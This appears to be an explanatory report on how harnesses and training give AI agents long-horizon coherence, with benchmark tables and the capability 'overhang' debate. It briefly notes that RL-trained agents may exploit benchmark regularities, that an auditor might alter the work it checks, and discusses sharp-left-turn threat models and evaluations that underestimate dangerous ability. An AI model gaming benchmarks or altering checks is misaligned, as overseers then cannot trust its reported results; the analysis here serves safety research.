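- Goal mode prompted the agent to write down a goal for the task at the start, keep it active and mark it complete only after validating the work.
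- The Ralph loop started a fresh agent in the same workspace up to 100 times, for at most two hours each. Each agent read and updated a progress file, and the harness added feedback from the task's judge to that file before the next one began.

The table gives the average scores out of 100 and five of the individual tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 base | GPT-5.5 goal | GPT-5.5 Ralph | GPT-5.4 base | GPT-5.4 goal | GPT-5.4 Ralph |
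|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 38.5 | 32.8 | 62.2 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 23.2 |
| Writing a storyboard for an advertisement | 77.0 | 88.3 | 97.3 | 65.7 | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| Building a compiler | 72.4 | 70.6 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 51.2 |
| Extending the backend of a web application | 62.5 | 62.5 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
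| Building a symbolic integration engine | 44.0 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 37.2 |

For GPT-5.5, the three averages are within a point of one another, but the harness's effect varied widely between tasks. The Ralph loop beat the base harness on nine of the 14 tasks, and big losses on the compiler, the web backend and a mathematical proof nearly cancelled the gains. Fresh sessions may have done worse on those three because much of the agent's understanding never reached a progress file, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

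GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points on average from goal mode. More than four-fifths of that gain came from two tasks, the web backend and the integration engine, and the average gain on the other 12 was only 1.2 points. Each score averages at most three runs, and connection problems left several GPT-5.4 scores with only one or two, including the goal-mode score for the integration engine, which has two. The result is only slight evidence that a written goal helps a weaker model more.

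These gains are smaller than those in *LoopsBench*, probably because the base harness already kept the agent from stopping. The experiment therefore measured only what a written goal or a fresh context window adds to that.

Another *EdgeBench* experiment shows why a restart has to preserve the work. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. When the researchers split the same time into six attempts that each started from scratch, the best attempt scored 36.1 on average. The Ralph loop also clears the context window, but it keeps the workspace and the progress file.

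### Recovering from a crash

Long runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server breaking down. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company dealt with this in its hosted service for long-running agents. At first, the harness, the agent's working files and the session record all sat in one container, an isolated environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed.

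Anthropic then separated the session, the harness and the container. The session became a log outside the harness, and the harness adds each event to it as it happens. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The container where the agent runs code and edits files can also be replaced. If it fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new one.

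Like GrepMem's searchable log, this log keeps the full history after compaction, so the harness can fetch the events just before a particular action.

A resumed run carries over the agent's mistakes along with its progress, and so does a session that starts from a handoff document. Correcting these mistakes requires checking the actual files or application.

### A cycle of managing, executing and auditing

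Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built such a check into every step. Their harness, developed at Alibaba, divides the work among three roles, normally all filled by the same model:

1. The manager keeps a written record of requirements, finished outputs and established facts. It sets one subtask at a time, with criteria for success. It has no access to the files or applications, so it relies on the audits.
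2. The executor receives the subtask in a fresh context window and has up to 30 minutes to carry it out. The harness then discards the executor's history and keeps a short report.
3. The auditor, also starting fresh, inspects the result with tools that are meant only for reading. It may use the executor's report to find things, but it has to base its verdict on what it observes. If the harness detects that the auditor changed the work, that audit can't count as proof of completion.

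The manager marks an item complete only when a clean audit supports it. It then sets another subtask, declares the whole task done, reports that it is blocked or asks the user for help. The cycle can run up to 25 rounds.

The researchers compared the same models' success rates with and without this harness on three benchmarks. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that mix graphical applications with the command line, Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses only the command line, and OSWorld 2.0 has 108 desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

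| Benchmark | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3% for Opus 4.7. The figures in the table correspond to seven and 12 tasks out of 34.)

The WeaveBench result is the strongest. Both runs used Claude Code to do the work, and the number of completed tasks rose from 59 to 92. Terminal-Bench is also a matched comparison.

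The OSWorld results are weaker evidence. Qwen's threefold improvement is a rise from three tasks to nine. LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, while the runs without it could only act through the screen, one action at a time. The way an agent acts can affect its score a good deal on this benchmark. In the official results, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when limited to single actions and 18.2% when it could group them.

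The cycle can prevent an agent from getting stuck. In one task, Qwen had to use Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, to analyse a video call, and one of its dialog boxes stopped responding. In plain Claude Code, the model recognised the problem but kept returning to the same box for more than 400 steps, and it scored 0.59 out of 1. With LongHorizon-Harness, the manager's record listed the evidence that was still missing, later executors collected it, and the score rose to 0.92.

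The added roles can greatly increase token use. With the harness, Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench and 3.6 times as many output tokens on OSWorld. The auditor accounted for between 19% and 38% of the tokens on the three benchmarks, and the manager for no more than about 8%. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen used 24% fewer tokens with the harness but did better, so extra computing cannot explain all the gains.

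The harness's effect on token use also depended on the model. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, Qwen's average use rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens with the harness, while Opus 4.7's fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of repair. Average scores rose from 0.52 to 0.73 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.81 for Opus, so Qwen with the harness outscored Opus without it. However, Qwen did worse with the harness on six of the 17 tasks, and Opus did worse on five.

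These comparisons add the manager, the fresh context windows and the auditor all at once, so they don't show how much each contributes. Gains were largest on tasks where the agent had to keep track of many interdependent things. They were smaller on several kinds of short analytical task in Terminal-Bench, and scores on some of those fell. Ma and colleagues conclude that an audit can detect a wrong result and prompt another attempt, but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

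A very low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. On six of the game tasks, Qwen scored 0.04 or less in plain Claude Code, but between 0.30 and 0.92 with the harness and the same weights.

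## The view that better harnesses could release ability models already have

Some researchers suspect that existing models already have most of the ability needed to work coherently on many long tasks, and that current software fails to bring it out. In Ma and colleagues' game tasks, for example, some of Qwen's scores rose from near zero to respectable levels when only the harness changed.

### The argument in steps

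The argument has four premises:

1. Models already have the skills that the individual steps of a long task call for, such as reading code, running a test or comparing two documents.
2. On long tasks, they fail mainly because they forget things or lose track of the goal.
3. Software can fix both problems with notes, searchable logs, plans and checks.
4. Such software is cheap to write and spreads fast.

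If all four are true, existing models could become much more coherent without new training.

The first premise has some direct support. Xia and colleagues saw models give up on questions that they usually answered correctly. But GPT-5's consistent failures on some of METR's tasks may mean that it lacked some of the skills they required.

The size of the possible gain depends mostly on what share of an agent's errors comes from lost information. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, which gives it an even chance of completing 69 in a row. If lost information causes four-fifths of its errors and a new harness prevents all of those, the agent gets 99.8% of steps right and has an even chance of completing 346 in a row. If lost information causes only a fifth of the errors, the same harness raises the number of steps from 69 to 86.

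That share probably varies a lot between tasks. Kimi K3's failures on Terminal-Bench 4, for example, had more to do with poor checking than with lost memory. Since a harness can also supply checks, this is evidence only against the version of the premise that blames forgetting alone.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. GrepMem's searchable log greatly improved a small model's recall without changing its weights, but Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad did not help on longer tasks.

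The fourth premise is the easiest to defend. Basic harnesses and restart loops take little code. *The Agency Overhang* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers build scaffolds to work with any model and that improving agents this way doesn't take much computing power. Anyone with access to a model can therefore try a newly published harness immediately. Good harnesses can still take skilled work, as Anthropic found with its checker.

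### How easy gains could pile up

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained how an overhang could build up. He defended publishing research on what AI agents can do, even if doing so sped up their development. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had asked him to set out his views.

Christiano's overhang argument starts from the billions of dollars companies were investing in larger language models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agent design mattered greatly to overall performance, small further investments could bring large improvements. He called these untouched gains "dry tinder". As the incentives grew, investment would rise quickly and developers would make the easy improvements in a short time.

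Collecting some of the gains from better harnesses early leaves fewer for later. Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day in 2023, later progress would slow by half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days and noted that the slowdown could even be negative. He reasoned that it has to average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings the outcome forward by a day. The slowdown is likely to be above zero for neglected areas because investment in them can still grow easily.

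The half-day matters because Christiano valued later time more highly. He guessed that an extra day for technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, and in many cases much more, because researchers could then study systems closer to the dangerous ones. If a later day is worth exactly twice as much, gaining half a day later offsets losing a day now, gaining 0.9 days is a clear net benefit, and gaining nothing is a net loss. He expected the value of time for policy work to rise even more steeply.

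On these grounds alone, Christiano was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good or bad. He leaned towards good, partly because he thought agents built from readable parts were safer. But he strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a safety strategy, because developers were already pursuing the same improvements and extra effort would add little.

Christiano thought most of the risk over the next few years came from the possibility that AI would take humanity by surprise. His reasoning also suggests that early progress on agents could reduce that surprise. If developers improve agents while models are still weak, people learn sooner what agents can do, and fewer easy gains remain to arrive all at once when investment rises. He added that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this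 and slow progress beyond GPT-4.

*The Agency Overhang* describes the same gap but warns that rushing to build agents would make people less safe. It proposes pausing large training runs while researchers study agents built on weaker models. The pause would keep the gap from widening by holding back the models, while Christiano's reasoning favours doing so by letting harnesses catch up.

Christiano's condition about low investment no longer holds for programming, where Codex and Claude Code are major products, but it may still hold in other fields. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (Alfour, 2025) estimates that Claude Code's harness received at least ten times as many hours of work as the harness for Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business.

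In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small business. Anthropic thought many of the agent's mistakes very likely happened because it lacked scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. This supports the view that better harnesses could release ability models already have, although Anthropic also listed additional training among the remedies.

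### How one missing piece could hold back many skills

*The Agency Overhang* defines agency as the ability to form and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a cancer research programme. When it appeared, GPT-4 could already do many short mental tasks very well but could rarely carry out a long plan. The post warned that something, such as scaffolding or new training methods, might close this gap within weeks or months, taking AI systems from "relatively harmless to extremely dangerous". Its argument therefore does not depend on scaffolding alone.

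The 2023 post also describes how a model could write better scaffolding for itself, but describes this as unlikely to be very useful because agents were far worse than human programmers at the time. The ext harness now allows a limited version of this by letting an agent write rules for its own execution.

The November 2024 research proposal *Agency overhang as a proxy for Sharp left turn* tries to make the concern testable by experiment. A mentor at AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams do safety research, developed it with Iulia Levin. A sharp left turn is a hypothetical event where an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much further than the measures that keep it safe. The proposal describes a model as a network of states, in which safety training removes the paths that lead to dangerous ones. In this account, as the model generalises better, new paths to those states appear faster than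 developers can find and remove them.

The proposal's explanation of how this could happen quickly comes from an analysis by Victoria Krakovna and researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute. In this scenario, an AI improves steadily at many skills, but lacking one skill limits what it can do with them. Then some input makes all the existing skills much more effective at once. A few worked examples in a prompt can already have this effect on a small scale. Because the abilities were already in the model, safety methods that adjust the weights could not be applied in time.

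Coherence could plausibly be the missing skill. An agent that can write code, analyse sales and draft contracts still can't run a company if it loses track of what it has agreed to. A harness that fixed this would make all three skills more useful without making the model better at any of them.

The proposal's central hypothesis is that harnesses and prompting methods are still at an early stage, so better ones could significantly improve a model's performance without changing the model. The team planned to test this by trying to beat the best published results with narrow, highly specialised prompts and scaffolds. Many successes would mean that current evaluations underestimate what models can do. The leap in performance would also be a small, observable substitute for a sharp left turn. The team intended to share its report only with trusted researchers and laboratories, because new methods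 might advance AI capabilities.

Testing a model with a prompt that an expert has written for one task could show that the model has unused ability, but not that a general harness would release it. The expert may solve part of the problem while writing the prompt, and would have to do so again for the next task. A single harness that improved performance across many tasks its designers had not seen would be stronger evidence.

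*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post from 2024, describes a variant in which the unused ability belongs to a separate system. People might build models that plan and forecast well but pursue no goals. Once someone builds an agent that does pursue goals, it could consult those models from the start, so there would be no early period in which goal-seeking agents planned poorly and had little influence.

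### Why evaluations might miss an overhang

Gabriel Alfour's 2025 post applies the argument to safety rules. Alfour, who has studied openly available models at the AI company Conjecture, writes that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it, through better prompts, better scaffolding and study of the model's internals.

Alfour then argues that competition leaves newer models in the same position. Companies have to choose between studying the models they have and building the next ones, and they mostly build the next ones. He thinks the overhang would be much smaller if developers started on a new generation only once they were confident that they had got everything out of the current one.

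This matters because many safety policies rely on red lines, levels of ability that are supposed to trigger a response. A model tested with a mediocre harness may already be well past a red line when it first appears to reach it. For the test to remain valid, evaluators would have to get more out of the model than anyone else will in the following two, five or ten years.

A pause in training would not remove the problem, because harnesses could keep improving in the meantime. Alfour suggests that people might only begin to notice the overhang of unused ability during such a pause. Research to measure the overhang in advance also poses a problem, because methods for getting more out of old models would probably work on new ones.

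GPT-3's history is good evidence that people keep finding abilities in a model after its release, but we can infer little from it about how large the remaining gains are, or how many of them concern coherence. When a commenter asked for something useful that current models could do but didn't, Alfour listed prompting, fine-tuning, interpretability, scaffolding and sampling as ways to get more out of them. He argued that in three years people would know much more about using models, just as they had learned a great deal in the previous three. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so harnesses alone might not be able to release the overhang Alfour described, even if it is large. Several other commenters thought the overhang was small.

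### Unhobbling and what happened next

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, included unused model ability in its forecast for 2027. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that the forecast combined growth in training compute with more efficient algorithms. Each was worth half an order of magnitude a year, so together they would increase effective compute tenfold each year. The forecast then added gains from what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using the ability it has.

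His examples include large gains. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, but 14–23% with the scaffolding of the coding agent Devin. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and later improvements brought the score to nearly 40%.

But unhobbling covers more than harnesses. Aschenbrenner also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and other training after the main training run. Such training produced the rise from 5% to 20% on METR's tasks. The further rise to nearly 40% came from a mixture of training, tools and scaffolding, so it doesn't show the effect of tools and scaffolding alone.

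He expected the largest gain to come from models working for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He thought this would make an enormous difference, even if models were no more intelligent per token.

Aschenbrenner's essay offers less support for the view that software alone could release this ability. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its errors, since it already had most of the raw ability. But he wrote in a footnote that long-horizon work "will require a new kind of training", because the internet contains very few complete records of someone reasoning through a month-long project.

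According to Aschenbrenner, models in 2024 still had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly did not think before answering and could not go away to work on a problem for a day. Developers have since reduced all of these handicaps. Notes files and logs supply memory from outside the model, whereas reasoning before answering came largely from training. Agents that work for many hours depend on both external memory and trained reasoning.

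Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes Devin, gives training most of the credit for progress on SWE-Bench. He recalls that Devin was the first agent to reach 13%, in 2024, and attributes the rise to more than 75% since then to two years of reinforcement learning. This is a brief recollection, not a controlled comparison, but Yan has little reason to play down the contribution of harnesses, since Cognition's own product is one.

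### What the view predicts

If current harnesses leave a lot of ability unused, a new one should produce large gains on long tasks with the same model weights. A fair test would also give both harnesses roughly the same compute, because a harness that makes three times as many attempts may score higher without making the agent more coherent.

The timing of progress is another test. If the overhang is large, an old model's best score should keep rising for months or years after its release, as developers learn to use it. If old models barely improve and nearly all progress comes when new ones appear, the overhang is probably small.

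One commenter on Alfour's post suggests a stricter test, which is whether the best models from six, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. If the overhang view is right, the older models should close a good part of the gap, though not necessarily all of it. The gains should also be largest in fields where developers have put little work into harnesses, such as running a business, and smaller in programming.

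Companies can retrain a model between major releases, sometimes to suit a particular harness. Gains between releases therefore support this view only if the weights stayed the same.

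## The view that training supplies most long-horizon coherence

A harness can give a model a notes file, but the model still has to decide what to write in it and when to reread it, and recognize when the plan in it has failed. Some researchers think that these habits account for most long-horizon coherence and that models acquire them in training. Software still matters on this view, because no model can work past its context window without somewhere to store its progress. But basic storage is so easy to build that it can't explain why some agents stay on task much longer than others.

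The view also implies that hand-built structure will lose value, because developers can train a model directly on the jobs that engineers built harnesses to do. They mostly use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

### Why memory takes skill to use

The quality of a summary depends heavily on the model that writes it. In one experiment, *CompactionRL* (2026) used the same model to work on a set of software tasks and changed only the model that summarised the history during compaction, which made a large difference to the results. The finding also gives harness designers a reason to rely less on summaries, for example by keeping a complete log.

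Agents have to write notes before they know what they will need. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) measures how far these notes fall short of notes chosen with hindsight, and calls the gap "write-time regret". To reduce it, the researchers score each note by how well a model later performs when relying on it, then train the note writer to prefer higher-scoring notes.

*SWE-MeM* (2026) found that in longer runs, coding agents often repeated work because they failed to reuse conclusions already in their compressed memory. The harness had preserved the information and presented it to the model, so the failure was in how the model used it.

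Recognising a failed plan also takes judgement. Kimi K3 sometimes noticed a discrepancy in its work on Terminal-Bench 4 and explained it away. But software can help. Ma and colleagues' manager and auditor, for example, got Qwen past a frozen dialog box.

### Training models to manage their own memory

The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) describes Memory-R1, which trains one agent to add, update, delete or skip entries in external memory, and another to filter the retrieved entries. *Mem-α* (2025) trains agents to choose between several memory tools. Explaining the tools in the prompt may not be enough, because complicated instructions can confuse small models. The trained agents also handled inputs much longer than those they were trained on, which suggests they learned something general about managing memory.

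In *Memex(RL)* (2026), the agent learns through training when to compress its context, a decision the harness usually makes using a fixed token limit. The harness shows the agent how full its context is at every step, and training penalises runs that overflow. The agent can learn to wait when it has nearly finished, or to compress early when it reaches the end of a subtask.

CompactionRL includes compaction in practice runs, so training can reinforce summaries that lead to finished tasks. SWE-MeM splits each practice run wherever the agent compressed its history, so the model learns from the same shortened record it would have in real use. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to use files as memory on long tasks, through ordinary file operations that models already learned in their initial training.

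According to the survey, these methods usually reward only the final answer, so they don't directly train the agent to store accurate memories. The agent may also learn to exploit regularities in a benchmark.

Yang and colleagues' experiments show that the relative value of training and software depends on the task. On questions about long logs, the search tool contributed far more than training. On sets of research questions, the model scored higher with the tool than without it only after training, partly because training lowered its score without the tool.

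Another obstacle is the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model learns between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pre-training, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Pre-training gives the model feedback on every token, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning may work for hours before receiving a single reward. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, so a harness that checks intermediate results may remain the more efficient solution for the longest tasks.

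### Habryka's reply to Christiano

The disagreement about training and scaffolding goes back to at least 2023. Christiano's case for agents built from readable parts assumed that developers would keep building them that way, with a model solving small tasks that people could understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano's post that he doubted they would.

Habryka argued that splitting a task into parts that people could follow improved performance on almost nothing. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that had a language model break a goal into subtasks and work through them, and said it did not work. He agreed that prompting a model to think more productively could help, but doubted that it helped to start a separate process for a subproblem and pass the answer back up.

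Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, rewarding them for the final result and letting them work out how to reach it. More of the planning would then happen inside the model. He thought this was the fastest route to capable agents and among the worst for safety, because such agents would be hard to audit.

Christiano replied that models already performed much better with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and with simple ways of splitting up tasks and using tools. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its written reasoning and its work with tools would keep widening. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" to performance, probably smaller than those from the human-feedback training that developers already used.

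Habryka asked for a realistic task on which splitting up the work beat good prompting. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code. Its harness has separate parts that choose the next goal, store programs that worked and check whether the agent has met the goal. Its developers removed parts one at a time and found that they mattered. Voyager also did much better than Auto-GPT.

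Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example. It refutes the strong claim that such structure never helps, but it is weaker evidence about harnesses in general because it relied on very detailed prompts written for one game. The commenter conceded that end-to-end training could produce a better agent, but argued that training is expensive and that someone would often get a scaffolded version working first. Habryka suspected that people outside the AI companies built elaborate scaffolds because they couldn't train the models. He thought that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and add a simpler scaffold that mattered less.

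Later events supported Habryka's view of the importance of training. In 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. By October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was describing a "massive shift" over the previous year in how companies trained leading models. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. Walden Yan also attributes most of the progress on SWE-Bench to reinforcement learning.

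Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become much more important, although reinforcement learning was a large part of the reason. Habryka's doubts about splitting up tasks have held up less well. Subagents are now common in coding tools, and Qwen did much better on WeaveBench when Ma and colleagues divided the work among three roles.

### Whether reinforcement learning has used up the overhang

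Alfour's 2025 post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* revived the argument. One commenter guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4's release, because reinforcement learning had since drawn out much more of the ability that was easy to reach. The commenter expected reinforcement learning to do a reasonable job on the kinds of task used in training. Another noted that xAI had spent about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training it.

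The first commenter accepted that models might have unused ability on messy, real-world tasks whose results are hard to check. To put a rough limit on this ability, the commenter suggested assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy tasks as it already is at the tasks used in training. For example, if a model can finish a day-long programming project, evaluators could assume it could also finish a comparable piece of office work. This matters for the coherence threshold because gathering money or influence over months is messy work that companies have little reason to train models on.

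Spending far more on computing power at run time might bring out more of a model's ability. The commenter guessed that spending as much as a human worker's wages, or much more, could produce results 6 to 12 months sooner. The cost would make this somewhat impractical. GPT-5's most intensive reasoning setting was already fairly expensive, and existing ways of using extra compute did not seem to bring very large returns.

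Another participant objected that this didn't show there was little room for improvement, because a much better method may exist even if GPT-5 uses its computing power reasonably well. They also argued that the overhang could grow as models advance, because elicitation methods that work now may gradually stop working on more capable systems. A limit based on known methods would not reveal this growth.

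Alfour replied that the overhang had grown in some respects, because companies were moving quickly, and shrunk in others, because people collect the easiest gains first. He thought there were still "massive returns" to spending just an hour learning to write better prompts.

The commenter's argument is most convincing for programming, where companies have used a lot of reinforcement learning and can check results automatically, and applies less to running a business. A third commenter saw far fewer failures of agency in Claude Code than in Vending-Bench or AI Village, a project in which agents operate computers, and attributed many of those failures to poor elicitation. But this commenter also said that Claude Code had both a better harness and more reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

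### METR's scaffolds and commercial coding tools

Alfour also claimed that tools such as Cursor and Claude Code were much better at programming than models fine-tuned for it, mainly because of their scaffolding. Another commenter was sceptical. With only a tool for running commands, Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems on SWE-Bench, compared with 74% in a fuller set-up.

That gap is small for single tasks, but it would matter more in a long project. Suppose a project requires the agent to get five such tasks right. If the results are independent, the agent with the basic tool succeeds 14% of the time and the agent with the fuller set-up 22%.

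The commenter also cited METR's hard work to improve its own agents, probably referring to METR (2024), a study that tested several versions of GPT-4, including the raw pre-trained model, in a series of harnesses. The commenter said that METR's agents beat many commercial scaffolds of the time on its tasks, but that the gains were tiny compared with those from OpenAI's additional training, and that waiting six months for better training would have achieved more than METR's engineering. The commenter took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold available three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically.

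Alfour answered that Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that METR does not specialize in building coding agents. If evaluators are poor at elicitation, their failure to improve a model is weak evidence of what specialists could do with it. He also thought evaluators would either miss important abilities and give people false confidence, or become good at elicitation and publish methods that made AI more capable.

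The popularity of commercial tools is weak evidence that they make models more coherent, since people may pay for a convenient interface. The commenter noted that companies advertise SWE-Bench scores when they release models, but Cursor and Claude Code don't. Alfour's point about evaluators is stronger. METR itself reported difficulty finding published agents that worked in its setting, because some needed feedback on each of several attempts, which its tasks did not allow.

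The sceptical commenter took one kind of overhang more seriously, in which further training releases ability that a model already has. Reasoning models had shown that this overhang existed, but it was unclear how much remained. Existing models could therefore still have a lot of unused ability that no new harness would release, but that someone with a copy of the weights could release through further training.

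### What the view predicts

If training supplies most coherence, the same model should perform about equally well in any harness that keeps the agent running and preserves its work. Large improvements should arrive with new models. Parts of a harness should also become unnecessary as developers train models to do the same jobs.

EdgeBench's continuation experiment fits the first two predictions fairly well. In the same base harness, GPT-5.5 outscored GPT-5.4 by 16.5 points on average, almost three times the largest average gain either model got from changing harnesses. Qwen's large gain on WeaveBench doesn't fit, because the comparison harness was plain Claude Code, which was already a serious product.

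Improvements that coincide with new models are harder to interpret. They could come from pre-training or a larger context window as well as from reinforcement learning on long tasks. An old model's scores may also stop rising because developers tend to abandon old models as soon as better ones appear.

Researchers could separate the effects of training and scaffolding by running an old model and a new model in both an old harness and a new one. If training supplies most of the coherence, the new model should keep most of its lead in the old harness, and the old model should gain little from the new harness.

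## The view that coherence belongs to the model and harness together

Some researchers reject the question of whether coherence comes from software or from training, because it assumes that each contributes separately. In their view, a model and a harness work on a days-long task together, acting in turn. The harness can store only what passes through it, and the prompt it assembles is all the model has to act on.

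*WHALE* (2026) expresses this mathematically, with θ for the weights and *h* for the harness. Together they determine how likely every possible run is, so the expected score is a single function of both, *J*(θ, *h*). Developers can improve either one while holding the other fixed, but each change alters the system that the next one has to improve.

The formula does not specify how much the two parts depend on each other. If a harness added ten points to every model's score, developers could credit those ten points to the harness and the rest to the model. The joint view matters in practice only if the gain from a harness depends heavily on which model it is used with.

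### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose a company releases a new model with a new harness, and the success rate on a set of long tasks rises from 40% to 75%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) To find out where the 35 points came from, someone has to test the two missing combinations:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
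| New model | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Gain from the new model | 15 points | 25 points | |

The main effect of the harness is its average gain across the two models, 15 points. The main effect of the model is 20 points. The interaction is the difference between the harness's two gains, 20 − 10 = 10 points.

The main effects add up to the full 35 points because each includes half of the interaction. The new harness alone adds 10 points and the new model alone adds 15, while the last 10 appear only when the two are used together. If the new model and harness together had scored 65%, there would be no interaction. If the score had stayed at 40% with either one alone, the whole gain would come from combining them.

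The size of an interaction also depends on the unit. A harness might double any model's time horizon, from one hour to two for an old model and from four hours to eight for a new one. The new model gains four times as many hours, but there is no interaction when the gain is measured in doublings, because each model gains one.

### The claim that harnesses matter more than models

The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that benchmarks wrongly credit models with gains that come from harnesses. It defines harness variance as how much one model's score varies across harnesses, and model variance as how much scores vary across models in one harness. Its thesis is that harness variance is often at least as large as model variance.

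They restrict this thesis to frontier models of comparable ability working on long tasks, meaning tasks that need several steps of tool use, error recovery and context management. It doesn't cover cases where one model is dramatically more capable than the others.

A factorial experiment, which runs every model in every harness, could refute the thesis if it used long tasks and comparable models and showed that model variance is larger on average than harness variance. The smallest design Zhang and colleagues accept tests two models in two harnesses.

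Their theoretical argument comes from control theory. The model never receives the full state of the task, only the part that the harness selects, and information about errors reaches it only through the harness. Their conclusion that long-horizon coherence is a property of the harness goes too far, because the model often writes the information that the harness later supplies. In *CompactionRL*, the success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% across the models tested as summary writers.

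Zhang and colleagues also ran a factorial experiment with three models and three harnesses. They chose models within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard and ran each twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history and had no retries or checks. The improved one summarised old steps, searched them for relevant material and retried failed tools. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. The table gives success rates in per cent.

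| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average harness variance was 7.8 times average model variance (18.48 versus 2.37 squared percentage points). Both figures include the interaction between model and harness, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) shows for averages of this kind. When the interaction is separated, the variance is about 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction.

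Most of the variation therefore came from harness improvements that helped all three models, which is stronger evidence that harnesses matter than it is for the joint view. The interaction between model and harness was still large enough that a different model came first in each harness, although Kimi led by only half a point in the improved one.

The experiment is a weak test of the thesis. By the benchmark's estimates, 91 of the 100 tasks would take a person less than an hour, and the agents had at most 50 steps. The researchers also purposely picked similar models and dissimilar harnesses. Leaving out the deliberately basic harness reduces the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3.

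A broader comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), pointed the other way. Across eight models and four harnesses, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. That doesn't refute the thesis, since the models included smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. But there is no agreed test of which models are comparable, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard scores they relied on also depend on harnesses. Without such a test, defenders of the thesis can dismiss almost any contrary result by saying that the models were too different.

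### Why developers train models inside harnesses

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does during training. If the training harness never provides the tools or information that call for an ability, the model has no occasion to use it. *HarnessX* (2026) describes this as a ceiling on training. *Co-Harness* (2026) therefore alternates between improving the harness and training the model. A better harness produces cleaner runs for the model to learn from, and the stronger model then exposes harness weaknesses that a weaker model never reached.

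Companies train this way too. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI writes that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", including its tools and compaction (quoted in Willison, 2026). The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, used CompactionRL in its training.

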